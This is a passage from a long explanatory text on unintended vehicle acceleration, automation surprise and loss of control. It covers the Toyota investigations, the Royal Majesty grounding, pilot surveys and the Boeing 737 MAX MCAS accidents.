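The reduced braking figures are illustrative, but NHTSA described the same effect. The brakes on its test cars could overcome a wide-open throttle, but prolonged or repeated rapid braking could weaken the power assistance until a car with a stuck accelerator might no longer stop. A driver who pumped the pedal can therefore truthfully report that the brakes did nothing, even if a mechanic correctly finds them sound. A driver who thought to shift to neutral would disconnect the engine. Weakened assistance does not explain why a car leaps from a parking space, because the booster normally still has its reserve in the first two seconds.

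NHTSA therefore blamed drivers pressing the wrong pedal for most complaints in which the car was stopped or nearly stopped when the incident began and the driver said the brakes didn't work. It attributed the few long, high-speed runaways, which it considered the most dangerous, to trapped pedals rather than pedal error.

### What NASA could and could not exclude

Another possibility was that the electronics had opened the throttle. In March 2010, NHTSA asked NASA, the US space agency, to look for such a fault. For NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), engineers sorted drivers' complaints by throttle opening and braking, compared them with warranty repairs, and drew up a fault tree. They then introduced electrical faults into pedals and throttles. They searched the source code with automatic tools and ran a model checker, a program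 that explores the possible sequences of events in software and looks for states that should never occur. They also exposed vehicles to electromagnetic fields and put electrical noise on their power and signal lines.

According to NHTSA's summary of the results, NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings and no software flaw that would produce them, and interference well above certification levels did not open the throttle. NASA did confirm that two faults together could, in theory, open it. The accelerator pedal sends the computer two voltages so that one can be checked against the other. A short circuit of just the right resistance between the two signals could go undetected. A second short, from a signal to the supply voltage, could then raise both readings to values normal for a pressed pedal, and the computer would open the throttle. NASA found no evidence that this had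 ever happened on the road.

Tin whiskers, hair-thin crystals that grow from tin-coated metal, can cause a short by bridging two conductors. NASA's engineers discussed them at length. NHTSA concluded that a particular short in one older type of pedal could cause small, irregular throttle openings, but that releasing the pedal closed the throttle and the brakes still worked. Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that has long criticised the agency, objected in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) that the study was narrow and that whiskers and the pedal sensors deserved more weight. The firm is right that such shorts occur, but the full-throttle scenario requires two of them, each within a narrow range.

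A search that finds no defect is only as reliable as it is thorough, and software is hard to search thoroughly. Michael Barr, a software expert who later examined Toyota's code for plaintiffs, made this point in a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). He wrote that NASA had not ruled out software as the cause and had concluded only that it could not find the defect. He claimed that his team had found it.

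### The Oklahoma trial

Barr's claim reached a jury in October 2013. In September 2007, Jean Bookout, then 76, was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, it sped up and neither the brake nor the emergency brake slowed it. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration did not include the 2005 Camry (Carrier Management, 2013), so a trapped or sticking pedal was not the obvious explanation.

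The software in an engine computer consists of many small programs, called tasks, which take turns on the processor. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that Barr and another expert, Philip Koopman, told the court how a single bit of memory could flip and how the failure of a task could disable the fail-safes. If the task that sets the throttle stops running while the throttle is open, the motor gets no new command and the throttle stays open. NASA's two-fault scenario is improbable because two separate things must go wrong, but the failure of one task can remove both the control and the check on it if the same program does both jobs. Designers of industrial machinery use an independent safety layer for this reason.

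The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family. KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013) reported that the jury also found the company had acted with "reckless disregard" for others. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jurors could consider punitive damages, and continued to insist that the car had no flaw.

The verdict is weaker evidence about Toyota's cars in general than it may seem. The experts described a way the throttle could stay open, but a dead task leaves no trace in a wrecked car, because restarting the computer restarts every task. The most direct evidence about this crash was the skid marks on the road. Esdale, one of Bookout's lawyers, said that Toyota could not explain them away, and in his view they showed that she was braking. If he is right, they are strong evidence against the theory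 that she pressed only the accelerator. They do not show whether something held the throttle open, or what it was.

### What a recorder can and cannot settle

Most modern cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, accelerator position and brake use around a crash. In 2010 NHTSA inspected cars whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration and read their recorders. The data indicated that the drivers had pressed the accelerator and either didn't brake or braked only in the last second or so. The only exception was a case in which the pedal was trapped.

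This is the best evidence for the pedal-error explanation, but it is incomplete. A recorder saves data only after an impact hard enough to trigger it, so a driver who regains control or scrapes a kerb may leave no record. It typically records whether the brake was on but not how hard it was pressed, so the data look much the same whether the driver pressed hard or too lightly to overcome the engine.

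The more serious objection is that the fault under investigation may also corrupt the recorder's data. In a car with an electronic throttle, the accelerator reading generally comes from the same sensors and computer that control the engine. If two short circuits produced the voltages of a fully pressed pedal, the recorder would store a fully pressed pedal. A software task that stopped running could also leave an old value in memory. An investigator who relies on the accelerator data alone to establish where the driver's foot was is assuming that the sensors and computer worked correctly.

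The recorded brake signal is a useful check because it usually comes from a separate switch on the brake pedal. If the driver braked throughout but the data show no braking, the brake signal must have failed too, in the same seconds. One faulty computer could in principle corrupt both signals, but that is a much stronger claim than a faulty accelerator sensor, and an investigator should want some evidence for it. Agreement with a source outside the car's electronics, such as skid marks or security camera footage of the brake lights, is stronger evidence than a second reading from the same computer.

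Investigators can often identify mechanical faults from physical traces. Pollard and Sussman advised checking whether the engine still races after the car has stopped or been restarted, because a defective part is then probably still holding the throttle open. Front brake pads can show heat and wear from prolonged braking against the engine, and NHTSA used photographs of pads from two Lexus ES 350s to analyze whether the brakes had been effective. The absence of such marks means little if the incident lasted only four seconds.

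Bench tests can show that a fault is possible and how it could occur, but they are poor at ruling out a rare fault. Suppose a defect opens the throttle once in 100 million hours of driving. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would produce four runaways a year. A laboratory that ran one unit for three months, or about 2,200 hours, would have roughly one chance in 46,000 of seeing the defect. Engineers can improve the odds with heat, voltage and interference, as they did with the Audi units, but only if one of those triggers the defect.

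Drivers' accounts are the oldest evidence and the hardest to weigh. Many drivers are sure that they pressed the brake, and *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident* (2024) cites their certainty as a reason to question NHTSA's conclusion. But drivers who pressed the accelerator by mistake would also be sure, because they would have moved their foot if they had noticed. Pedal errors don't always end quickly. In Santa Monica in 2003, a driver's car travelled 750 feet (229 metres), killing ten people and injuring 63, in what NHTSA cites as perhaps the most tragic example of pedal error.

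NHTSA's handling of these accounts is somewhat circular. The agency sorts complaints by signs it associates with pedal error, and according to a National Academies review done for the agency, it took those signs from Pollard and Sussman. This saves effort, but an electronic fault that produced the same signs would be misclassified as pedal error and get less attention. The number of complaints classified as pedal error is therefore not evidence that Pollard and Sussman's 1989 conclusion still holds for cars with electronic throttles.

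The evidence supports pedal error as the usual explanation when a car suddenly accelerates from a standstill, and the 2010 recorder data strengthen that case. But the evidence does not justify treating every driver as mistaken. In the long, high-speed runaways, drivers who said the accelerator was stuck were probably right, and a single crash with skid marks needs its own explanation.

### Runaway electric cars

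In an electric car, the accelerator sends a signal to a computer, which controls the motor. In October 2023 Brian Morrison said his new MG ZS EV had become stuck at 30 mph near Glasgow. In the BBC's *'I was kidnapped by my runaway electric car'*, he described hearing a grinding noise, throwing his electronic key to the police through a van window, and holding down the power button without effect. Officers stopped the car by letting it run into the back of their van and braking. Morrison said a recovery technician's diagnostic check found pages of faults.

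Police Scotland confirmed the controlled halt, which caused no damage, and MG said it wanted its engineers to inspect the car. No public finding from that inspection shows what happened, and most of the technical detail comes from Morrison. If his account is accurate, this was a loss of control in the strict sense, since he tried every command that he and the police could think of.

In the next British case, which looked similar at first, the driver had faked a brake failure. On 6 March 2024 Nathan Owen called the emergency services from his Jaguar I-Pace and said that its brakes had failed. The car reached 86 mph and struck a police car 31 times before it stopped on the motorway. CPS's *Fraudster jailed after faking brake failure and hitting police car 31 times* (2026), from the prosecution service for England and Wales, gives the evidence against him. Police examined the car and found no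 fault, and their dashcam showed that he had used the brakes to stop. Data showed that he had made the first emergency call while the car was stationary, shortly after a finance company refused to lend him more money.

Car Dealer Magazine's *JLR put aside £50m to fight bad publicity* (2026) reported that investigators also found text messages in which he discussed ways of getting rid of the car. He pleaded guilty in June 2026 to dangerous driving and fraud, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years and three months in prison. For more than two years before the plea, the public had his dramatic account and Jaguar's denial. Evidence from outside the car, including phone records and police video, did much to settle the matter and did not depend on trusting Jaguar's software.

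In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crossed a junction in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and crashed into a house, fatally injuring Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged it, but data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system, so he was still the driver even while it was on.

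Many news reports, including AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), took the finding as clearing the software. They are probably right that the driver commanded the speed. But the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary findings do not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have been aiming for the brake or reacting to something the car did. The accelerator data also came from the car itself, so, like any such trace, it should be checked against the brake signal and the security video.

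Two days after the Katy crash, a Tesla driver looking for a parking space at a shopping centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania, jumped a kerb, hit three cars and struck a pillar. She told police that the car "was driving on its own", according to CBS News' *Tesla was "driving on its own" before crash in Pennsylvania, driver says*. Police were still investigating at the time. A low-speed start in a car park resembles the typical cases of the 1980s, so pedal error is the first explanation to consider, but Teslas can also steer and accelerate by themselves. An investigator needs to establish whether one of these features was on before asking which pedal the driver pressed.

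## Recognising automation surprise

A car can also speed up unexpectedly because of a setting its driver has forgotten. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a case from Degani's own driving. One rainy night, in slow highway traffic, he set the cruise control to about 40 mph. A few minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. At his exit he lifted his foot, intending to coast down the ramp and slowly take the bend into a busy junction. When the car dropped just below 40 mph, the cruise control opened the throttle and the car jumped forward. By his account, he lost control of it as it sped into the junction, which happened to be empty. Braking would have disengaged the cruise control, but he did not think of it before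 the bend.

The problem was the cruise control's mode, the setting that determines what a given input will do. If the cruise control is on but has no speed stored, lifting the foot lets the car slow down until it stops. If the driver has stored a speed and then overridden it, the car slows only to that speed. In Degani's car the switches looked the same either way, and no light showed that the cruise control had engaged. Andre and Degani diagrammed all the states the system could be in and found that even a driver who understood it perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen. The driver would have to remember pressing a button ten miles earlier, and they argue that a display should make this unnecessary.

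### How a surprise builds

Woods and Sarter found the same pattern in airliner cockpits, using simulator sessions, surveys and incident reports. It starts with a mismatch that nobody notices. The pilot may cause it by giving an input that would be right in another mode, or the automation may change mode indirectly, because of a sensor reading, its own internal logic or a side effect of an earlier pilot entry.

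As an airliner climbs towards the height that air traffic control has assigned, its autopilot can switch by itself from climbing to altitude capture, a mode in which it prepares to level off. If the controller then assigns a lower height and the pilot dials it in, the autopilot may no longer respond to the dial, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off at either height.

The cockpit shows a change of mode, usually as a short code on the main flight display, but pilots have other things to look at and can miss it. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". The crew then keep acting on the mode they believe is active and wrongly predict what the automation will do next, although nothing has gone wrong with the flight yet. They usually discover the error only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where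 it should have started to descend, and by then they may have little time to recover.

This late discovery leads pilots to ask questions about the automation. Woods and Sarter extended a list of them by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, which includes "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "Why did it do this?" Two other entries come closer to loss of control: "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want." A pilot who says either may have a working command available but not know which one it is.

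Woods and Sarter also quote Lanir's (1995) joke definition of an "agent" (a program that acts on its user's behalf) as a program whose interface is "so obscure that the user must think of it as a quirky ...". The joke fairly explains why people say that a machine has a mind of its own. When they can't see the rule that it follows, they describe the machine as a character with moods and intentions.

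According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the operator's understanding of how it works has gaps. Degani's cruise control met the first two conditions, but the gap was in his memory and not necessarily in his understanding.

These conditions also leave signs that an investigator can look for. One is an input that would have been sensible in a different mode, such as lifting a foot off the accelerator to slow down. Another is a logged mode change, shortly before the event, with no recorded command to explain it. Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. A report that blames only "driver error" therefore leaves out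 the machine's part in the event.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

An automation surprise can develop over more than a day. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, and ran aground the following night on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. The autopilot was steering along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the receiver stopped getting satellite signals, and after a short recovery it lost them for good. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the antenna cable, which had come away from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked.

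When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, as its maker, Raytheon, had designed it to do. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known point, its compass heading and its speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 9 centimetres wide. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it.

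The receiver marked its estimated positions as invalid when sending them to the autopilot. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, had not programmed it to read that mark, because its engineers expected a receiver that lost the satellite signal to send blanks or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions. The NTSB found that the industry's data standard had no agreed way of reporting dead reckoning, but that STN Atlas could and should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

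As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost exactly while the east-north-easterly wind and the sea pushed the ship off its track by an average of half a nautical mile an hour.

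The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The second officer said he never used it to verify the GPS. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared the two, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately.

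On the last evening there were signs that the ship was off course. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. After 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see. The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the master telephoned to ask about the next buoy, the second officer said he had seen it, although he had not. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

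At about 22:20 the ship suddenly swung to port, then sharply to starboard, and heeled. No officer had doubted the ship's position until then. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered hard right rudder. The ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

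The autopilot had been steering by estimated positions for about 33½ hours (the NTSB gives more than 34, roughly the time since the ship left the pier). For nearly all of that time, an automation surprise was developing. Manual steering worked, the officers knew how to use it, and a change of course earlier in the evening would have kept the ship off the shoal. Calling the event an automation surprise is debatable only for the last minutes. At 14 knots, the ship covered about 2.2 kilometres between the first swerve and the grounding, while the officers worked out where they were.

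Investigators established the time of the failure by comparing two of the ship's recorders. One logged course and speed from the GPS receiver, and after 13:11 on the first day it recorded only courses of 197° and 000° and a speed of 12.7 knots. The course recorder showed that the ship was steering about 336°.

The depth alarm would also have warned the crew, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, if it had been set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. The officers said this was their normal setting, but investigators found it at zero, the setting for harbours, where it would otherwise sound all the time.

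### How often surprises happen

Accidents are a poor guide to how common automation surprises are, because most surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot experiences about three a year. At the pilots' median of 28 flights a month, that is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of reviewed cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong height or speed. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

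The survey asked each pilot to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after a pilot had programmed a new one. The respondent wrote that the reason was clear but the turn was still surprising for a fraction of a second. Such moments are hardly dangerous, but the survey could count only surprises that pilots had noticed and remembered. The officers of the Royal Majesty would have had nothing to report at nine o'clock on the evening the ship ran aground, because they had not yet noticed that it was off course.

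In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested whether pilots understand the automation that surprises them. They gave 202 airline pilots short written descriptions of automation doing something unexpected and asked them to list as many causes as they could. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all responded to the take-off case and half responded to each of the others. The table shows how many gave only explanations that the researchers accepted as correct.

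| Situation | What the automation did | Pilots with only correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot turns sharply to join the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | Overshot the beam and came back from the other side | 83% |
| Air traffic control assigns a lower height while the aircraft is levelling off | Had already begun to capture the old height, and kept climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selects a turn immediately after take-off | Flew straight on, because it does not turn below a certain height | 48% |
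| Air traffic control changes the runway during the arrival | Kept the last heading, because the change left a gap in the flight plan | 29% |
| The aircraft must pass certain points at certain heights on the way down | Missed the heights, which depend on calculations that the pilot cannot see | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but these are numbers of pilots, not percentages. Either way the spread is large, and Mauro and colleagues attribute it to complexity. The first case is familiar because a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the radio beam after too sharp a turn, whereas hand flying has nothing like an altitude capture mode. In the last two cases the flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates the descent, uses data that the cockpit does not readily show.

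Neither rank, flying hours nor source of training predicted which pilots would explain the cases correctly, although the captains in the sample had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. The test was on paper, so pilots had less information than they would have had in a cockpit, and some cases may not have matched the aircraft they flew. These limits may have lowered all the scores, but they do not easily explain why the more experienced pilots did not do measurably better.

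Trippe and Mauro (2015) took a third approach in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysing incident reports. They found that surprises arose from the automation and its displays, from other sensors and systems, and from weather and air traffic control. Inappropriate pilot actions contributed to a large proportion of them. Pilots did not always have to fly by hand to recover, so an investigator asking whether an effective command was available should count changing the mode as well as disconnecting the autopilot.

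### Attention or design

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises happen, and their two explanations lead to different remedies. One explanation concerns the individual operator. When a machine works well day after day, people check it less because checking never finds a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey, who developed a model of this kind, attribute surprises to too much trust in automation and to attention drifting away from the instruments. The natural remedy is to make operators more resistant to these habits.

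The rival explanation is that operators interpret each new cue in light of what they expect, and find innocent explanations for small discrepancies until one is too large to fit. Those expectations come largely from the machine's design and the operator's training, which therefore matter more than vigilance. On this view, designers should make machines easier to understand, and trainers should give crews practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

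De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the Dutch survey to choose between the overtrust and sense-making models. They reasoned that if overtrust caused surprises, a surprise should considerably reduce a pilot's trust, and pilots should need alarms or colleagues to notice it. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed. Among those who said how they discovered it, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sense-making model fitted better.

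Both results are weaker than they look. An overtrusting pilot would also notice when the aircraft turned the wrong way, so the 89% does not distinguish well between the explanations. People reporting on their own performance may also prefer to remember that they spotted the problem, though the two researchers consider this far-fetched.

De Boer and Dekker's figures on causes are more doubtful. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of the surprises, and De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence of poor understanding because aircraft systems seldom fail. That may be right, but it is their inference. They also report that lack of knowledge played a part in 19% of cases and too much trust in only 12%. The 12% is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots ticked, whereas the 63% can only be a share of the 180 surprises. Pilots named too much trust in 21% of the surprises. If the 19% is also a share of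 surprises, too much trust was a more common answer than lack of knowledge.

The Royal Majesty case supports the sense-making account on one important point. Before the voyage, the GPS had often become unreliable for a few minutes at a time, and the officers had learned to recognise this because the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. Neither happened on the voyage from Bermuda, so the officers, going by that experience, took the positions to be good. The NTSB also cites Wiener and Curry's idea that people come to rely on a backup warning instead of the main indicator it was meant to support. Here the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of the two small codes on the receiver's screen.

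The attention account explains the second officer's conduct better. The NTSB held that the unfamiliar lights and the missing buoy should have made him check the ship's position by every available means. Nothing about the equipment explains why he told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. The company was also partly responsible, because he had joined it on 1 May and stood watches alone after three weeks of on-the-job training, with no formal course or examination on the navigation system. The NTSB named both the officers' reliance on automation and the equipment's design among the probable causes.

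On balance, the evidence suggests that automation surprises are so common because of how the systems are designed. Mauro and colleagues found that correct explanations fell from 83% to 21% as the automation became more complex, while thousands of extra flying hours made no difference. Individual attention matters more to how a surprise ends, because a lookout's report is useful only if the officer acts on it.

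### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. A radar echo from a metal sign, a shadow that the camera software takes for an object, or a lorry in the next lane on a bend can lead adaptive cruise control or automatic emergency braking to slow the car. The controller is responding properly to a false estimate, as in Washington. The driver can usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator, which makes the event an automation surprise. Knowing the modes does not help much, because the driver cannot see what the software takes a shadow to be. Degani, by contrast, could have predicted his car's behaviour if he had remembered pressing the button.

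The driver behind may be in more danger. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds before its driver overrides the braking, by which time it has slowed to about 71 km/h. If a second car was following one second behind, or 28 metres, and has not slowed yet, the gap has shrunk to 20 metres and is closing at 8 metres a second. The cars will collide in about two and a half seconds if neither changes speed. The first driver could override the braking throughout, but the second driver can only brake their own car.

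Assisted steering tends to surprise people in the opposite way, by stopping quietly. A lane-centring feature needs visible lane markings, and where the paint is worn or a bend is too tight, it may switch itself off with only a change of symbol on the dashboard. An attentive driver corrects the resulting gentle drift at once, but one who was relying on the feature may not notice until the tyres reach the edge of the lane. Woods and Sarter describe the same weakness in aircraft, where an autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing until it nears the limit of the correction it can make. The crew then take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle, possibly with manual skills dulled by long hours of monitoring.

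### Displays and training

Woods and Sarter doubted that small improvements to the mode codes, or reminders to watch them more closely, would help much. They called for displays that draw attention to changes of mode, show what the automation will do next, and let a pilot see at a glance that something is abnormal. For the vertical part of the flight, they wanted something similar to the moving map, which shows an aircraft's position and planned route in one picture. These were proposals for manufacturers and airlines to build and test.

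A moving map can itself mislead operators. The Royal Majesty had one, and the NTSB concluded that its officers were "sailing the map display" and neglecting lights, buoys and lookouts. A false position is more convincing on a clear map than in a column of figures, so a map needs to show where its positions come from and make it obvious when the source has changed. The NTSB recommended that navigation systems compare independent position receivers, and that critical alarms continue until somebody silences them.

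More alarms can make matters worse, as thousands of weekly alerts did at the Washington Metro. Woods and Sarter caution against adding a new warning after each incident. A simple threshold tends to trigger an alarm too early or too late, and a sound that plays whenever the automation is working soon becomes a nuisance. They suggest feedback that grows stronger in stages as the automation nears its limits, but acknowledge that "near its limits" is hard to define in a way that suits every situation.

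Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots four things about every mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. The fourth would have covered both the altitude capture and Degani's cruise control. They think their results show a need for this training, but they did not test it.

Airlines have tried training pilots to manage their own reactions. Landman (2017) separates surprise, a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* reports interviews with ten pilots who had learned a method for dealing with both. They found the method useful and said it reduced stress, but they seldom carried it out in full and picked the steps that seemed most helpful. Ten interviews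 cannot show whether pilots who use the method recover faster. Pilots can also start the method only once they know something is wrong, and on the Royal Majesty nobody knew until the ship swerved.

Trippe and Mauro concluded that no single measure will prevent surprises, though a combination of better training, better displays and closer coordination with air traffic control may work. Training is the quickest of these to change, but airlines are under pressure to shorten it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach new systems. Some courses covered only a basic set of modes, and pilots learned the rest while flying passengers.

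## Telling surprise from loss of control: the Boeing 737 MAX and other aircraft

The officers of the Royal Majesty had a working command and several hours in which to use it. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, had minutes, and they knew from the moment of take-off that something was wrong. People have described both accidents as a machine overpowering its crew, and also as pilots failing to use a switch within reach. Three questions help to decide between such accounts:

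1. Did a command exist that would have changed the outcome?
2. Could anyone fairly expect this operator to know it?
3. Could it have taken effect in time?

The event is a loss of control if the answer to any of these questions is "no". Otherwise, it is an automation surprise or a human mistake, however bad the result.

No accident agency publishes these questions as a set, but investigators and researchers already address them separately. Recorded data can often show whether a command works. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report on the 2019 crash, infers the position of two switches that the flight recorder did not track. The computer kept commanding the tail to move but the tail stayed still, so the crew must have used the switches to cut off the motor. On knowledge, *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi,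 Degani and colleagues, distinguishes the machine model, which describes how a system behaves, from the user model, which is the pilot's picture of it. The NTSB answered the question about time in Washington, where the train's brake worked but the operator could not have stopped soon enough.

The second question is what the operator could fairly be expected to know, not what the operator actually knew. It departs from the definition of loss of control for two reasons. Investigators cannot recover a dead pilot's thoughts, but they can still examine training records, manuals and displays. And if the test were actual knowledge, any operator who forgot a familiar switch would count as having lost control of a machine that followed every command.

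### How MCAS moved the nose

An airliner has a small wing at its tail called the horizontal stabiliser. On a 737, an electric motor can tilt it to push the nose up or down. Pilots use it to trim the aircraft, which means adjusting it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The autopilot and some other systems drive the same motor. One of these systems, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was new on the MAX. Boeing designed it to make the column feel, and the nose respond, as they had on the previous generation of the 737.

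MCAS could act when the autopilot was off, the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were up, and the flight control computer read a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, a small vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them.

Each movement tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted nine seconds and took the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale that runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, with neutral at 4. Another full movement would have taken it to 0.

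A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches on the control column, which drive the motor directly. But using them also reset the system, which could act again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor still showed a high angle. Whether the crew could undo MCAS's movements therefore depended on how long they held the switch. On the Ethiopian flight, a two-second press reversed 0.2 units, about a twelfth of a full MCAS movement.

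Pulling the column back did not stop MCAS. A switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the direction of the trim, so pulling back can stop a faulty autopilot from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, because that was when Boeing wanted the column to feel heavier, so the design disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Barshi and colleagues drew this logic as a diagram of states and concluded that the aircraft would seem unpredictable to a pilot even though its designers could predict it completely, since the same pull would stop one kind of nose-down trim and not the other, and the pilot might not know which was happening.

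### Lion Air: one aircraft on two days

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly installed, faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, the nose-down movements began. After three of them the captain used the two cut-off switches to disconnect the trim motor. He reconnected it once, but the movements returned, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel, which moves the stabiliser through cables, and landed at Jakarta. A third, off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit.

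The crew made an incomplete entry in the defect log and the fault remained, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee. The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct what followed from the pilots' side:

- The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and warnings followed that the left and right instruments disagreed. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer had trouble finding.
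- The crew raised the flaps in stages, which allowed MCAS to act. After the first nose-down movement the captain had the flaps partly extended again, and the movements stopped.
- The flaps went up again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. The captain countered each movement with his thumb switch and restored the trim, but never mentioned it to the first officer.
- After 21 movements he handed over the controls. The first officer trimmed too little, the nose-down movements added up, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

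All 189 people aboard died. The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by using the cut-off switches, by pressing the thumb switch for long enough after each MCAS movement, or by leaving the flaps partly out. The captain used two of these methods without understanding why they worked, because nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed. While he was flying, the event was a manageable automation surprise.

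The first officer's last moments are harder to classify, but the answer to the second question is "no" for him. He had the same thumb switch on his own column, and pilots learn early to trim until the force on the column is gone, so one could argue that he had the command, knew it and misused it. However, he took over an aircraft that was in trim from a colleague who had been correcting it without comment, and he had no warning that it would not stay in trim. He didn't know that a system would undo his trimming five seconds after he released the switch, and it is too much to expect him to have worked this out while the nose fell.

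Boeing's argument has some merit. Pilots learn an emergency checklist for a runaway stabiliser on the 737, and it leads them to the cut-off switches whatever the cause. The previous day's crew used those switches without having heard of MCAS. But in a classic runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started. Another system, speed trim, also moves the trim wheel in short bursts during normal flight. Euronews (2019) reported the Indonesian finding that the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to malfunctions of the automated system.

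### Ethiopian 302: the right switch at the wrong moment

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Its pilots, unlike those of Lion Air 610, had some warning. In November 2018 the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive about repeated nose-down trim caused by one faulty sensor, and EAIB records that the airline added the directive to its flight manual the same month. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

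| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after lift-off the left vane's reading goes wrong and reaches 74.5°, while the right one shows about 15°. The captain's stick shaker starts |
| 05:39:45 | The captain calls for flaps up |
| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects after 32 seconds in use |
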